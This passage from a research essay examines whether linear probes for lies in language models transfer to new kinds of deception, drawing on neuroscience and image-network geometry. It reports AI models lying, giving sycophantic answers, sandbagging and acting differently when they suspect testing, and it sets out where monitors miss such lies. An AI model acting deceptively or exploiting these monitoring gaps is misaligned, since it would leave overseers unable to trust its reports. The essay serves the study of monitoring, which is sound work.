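They had more success with a direction for knowledge. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and the researchers inserted the same two denials after every question. The difference between the average activations for the two groups separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The two groups of questions also differ as text, and a classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. With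 a new set of more closely matched questions, this fell to 86%, and the direction built from that set still met all the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

This approach is promising because it is based on what makes the reply a lie and needs no examples of lying. However, it covers only lies about what the model knows, and on this dataset it uses the benchmark's question template and the denial's exact wording.

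### Parallel directions

Neuroscientists have measures that correspond closely to a transfer test. The best known come from Bernardi and colleagues (2020), who studied the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, brain areas involved in decisions and memory. One, cross-condition generalisation performance, is the score of a linear decoder trained under some task conditions and tested under others. Another, parallelism, measures whether the direction from one class average to the other is the same in each condition. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarises the 2020 result as showing that parallel directions support generalisation across conditions.

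For deception, the conditions could be two kinds of lie. One would subtract the honest average from the deceptive average for each kind and calculate the cosine of the angle *θ* between the two differences. If the activations vary equally in every direction, the AUROC after transfer is

Φ(*d* · cos *θ* / √2)

where *d* is the distance between the class averages in the new data, in standard deviations. In the two-axis example, *d* is 1 and the cosine is 0.32, which gives the 0.59 from before. If Yoo and Skapars' activations had such even noise, their AUROCs would imply cosines of about 0.36 for Insider Trading Report, 0.70 for Insider Trading Confirm and 0.24 for Sandbagging.

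Capacity gives no information about this angle, because rotating both classes of the new data together can change the cosine from 1 to 0 or −1 without changing their capacity.

A probe is reliably wrong on new cases when its direction has a negative cosine with the direction that separates them. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* gives an example from people who tracked their own position and that of their prey on a screen. A decoder trained to tell from brain activity whether the person was on the left or the right scored 0.73 on the position of the chosen prey and 0.32 on that of the unchosen prey. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels. The brain activity represented the unchosen prey's position along much the same axis as the person's own, but with left and right reversed. A similar reversal may occur with the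 harm-pressure lies on which probes score far below 0.5.

Learning can change the alignment. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, researchers trained a decoder to tell two task contexts apart when colours such as blue and green signalled them, then tested it when pink and khaki signalled the same contexts. At the start of learning, cells that distinguished the contexts with one pair of colours tended not to distinguish them with the other. By the end, one boundary worked for both pairs.

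Further training can make probes for truth transfer less well to new kinds of lies in language models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several types of true and false statements, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. On Llama 3.3 70B, these probes transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes for truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that transfers well on one version of a model therefore needs testing again after an update.

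Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the directions of two probes, *w*_A from the old data and *w*_B from the new:

similarity = *w*_Aᵀ *Σ* *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ *Σ* *w*_A · *w*_Bᵀ *Σ* *w*_B)

Here *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the new activations, so directions in which they hardly vary contribute little to the similarity. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, so it is unsurprising that it tracks AUROC closely when the new probe separates the new classes well. The similarity explains why transfer fails but can't predict failure, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labeled examples of the new kind of lie, and those labels are enough to test transfer directly.

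A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a shared direction exists even though most single datasets fail to reveal it. Varied training data help by making the easy cue unreliable. In the two-axis example, the benchmark could be mixed with an equal number of answers that lack the surface cue and are centred midway between the benchmark's classes on that axis. A probe trained on this mixture would score 0.98 on the benchmark and 0.70 on answers without the cue. If the cue were reversed in half of the training data, the probe would give the surface axis no weight and score 0.76 on both halves.

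However, the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie that Ying and colleagues tested it on, so this was a held-out test on a broader collection. Al Zami and colleagues report a transfer test with pooled data. On Llama, probes trained on all the other datasets together averaged about 0.92, excluding denials of hazardous knowledge. This suggests that pooling works well when the new lies resemble some of the lies in the training data.

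### Predicting transfer from geometry

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues investigated whether one can tell from benchmark activations alone if an image network will do badly on new data. They trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with different learning rates and other settings. All the networks correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear readout on photographs from classes the network had not seen.

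Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes differed widely on the new ones, and accuracy on the original classes was a weak and inconsistent guide to performance on the new ones. Networks with a lower effective dimension and utility on the original classes tended to do worse, as did those with a lower participation ratio. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues suspect that the features of the more compressed networks are too specialised. For example, a network can recognise most cows by the grass around them, but that feature helps little with new kinds of object.

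They then tested 20 published network designs, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train them. The researchers predicted that whichever set had the higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other collections, including flowers, cars and skin lesions, and made no prediction when the two measures disagreed. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), and they report that predictions based on ImageNet accuracy were right only 37% of the time.

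The 37% for ImageNet accuracy matches 67 of 180 comparisons, which would cover all 20 designs. On the same 126 comparisons as geometry, ImageNet accuracy was right about 40 times, or 32%. But comparing these percentages overstates geometry's advantage. Geometry favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 designs for which the results list a prediction, so always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 times, only 7 fewer than geometry. The better evidence for geometry is that the older weights won only about half of the comparisons among the six designs for which it gave no prediction.

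The results also vary by type of network. Eight of the 14 designs are from the RegNet family, and 58 of the 72 predictions for them were correct. Only 12 of 27 predictions were correct for the three vision transformers, whose architecture is the closest to a language model's.

The successful predictions concern new classes of images, for which each network got a newly trained readout. A deception monitor instead applies its old boundary between the same two classes to new answers. The closest test in the study used corrupted images, such as noisy or pixellated versions of the original photographs, which each network had to sort into the same classes with its existing readout. In that test, the relationship with compression disappeared, and accuracy on clean images was the best predictor. So the study gives no reason to expect the effective dimension of deceptive activations to predict whether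 a frozen probe transfers.

### Why a higher dimension can help

The finding about new classes is compatible with capacity theory, although it seems to contradict it, because in capacity theory a lower effective dimension makes classes easier to separate. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) developed a theory of learning from a few examples that helps explain why both can be true.

Suppose we have one labelled deceptive answer and one labelled honest answer, and we assign each new answer to the closer one. Each answer is 1 away from the centre of its class, the centres are also 1 apart, and the two classes vary in unrelated directions. We misclassify a new answer only when it and the labelled answer from its own class are more than 120 degrees apart, as seen from the centre of the class. This happens about 20% of the time if each class varies in 4 directions, but only about 2% of the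 time if each varies in 16, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

Capacity, by contrast, falls as the number of directions of variation grows. With many answers in each class and the origin midway between the centres, going from 4 to 16 directions raises the critical dimension from about 6 to about 22, which cuts capacity by almost three quarters. Each direction gives the classes another way to overlap after a random projection, whereas comparing distances uses all the dimensions at once, so the irrelevant variation tends to average out.

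High dimension alone does not ensure accurate learning from a few examples. Untrained networks also have high dimension, but *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, a 2024 review, reports that they learn new pairs of objects poorly from a few examples, while trained networks learn them very accurately. The distance between class centres also matters. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to brain scans and artificial networks. Dimension accounted for most of the differences in accuracy between network layers, and the distance between centres accounted for the differences between brain regions.

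The theory only partly explains Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues' result, because their readouts were trained on whole training sets. In monitoring, it would apply when investigators have confirmed a few cases of a new kind of lie and want to train a probe on them. Activations that vary in many directions might then help, even though they lower capacity.

### From ranking to alarms

*AgentDecept* warns that a probe with a high AUROC can still catch few deceptive cases. It tested probes on records of Gemini models carrying out tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the 37 deceptive runs when the cut-off was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. If the scores in both classes had followed normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with this AUROC would have caught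 79% and 71% at the same false-positive rates.

The false-alarm rate is per turn, and a run in the benchmark averages 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one in 28% of honest runs. The high AUROC suggests that the false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs. But even if only 2% of honest runs triggered an alarm, most alarms would be false when deception is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs were deceptive, the probe would catch about 6 of them and raise about 20 false alarms.

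*AgentDecept* fed Gemini's finished records to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations as it read them. Such a probe can detect contradictions between an agent's report and the earlier output of its tools, but not anything in Gemini's internal state that left no trace in the text. The result therefore doesn't show whether Gemini's own honest and deceptive activations are separable.

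Al Zami and colleagues read the activations of the models that lied and found a similar gap between ranking and detection. They set cut-offs to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and none of the six detectors they evaluated this way caught as many as half of the lies on any of the four models. A cut-off set on other data can do even worse. When Llama denied having hazardous knowledge, a probe at the middle layer ranked the lies well but caught none of them with a cut-off based on ordinary instructions.

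A cut-off chosen on a benchmark may also be wrong for ordinary use, because a model's activations may differ when it suspects that someone is testing it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models often suspect this.
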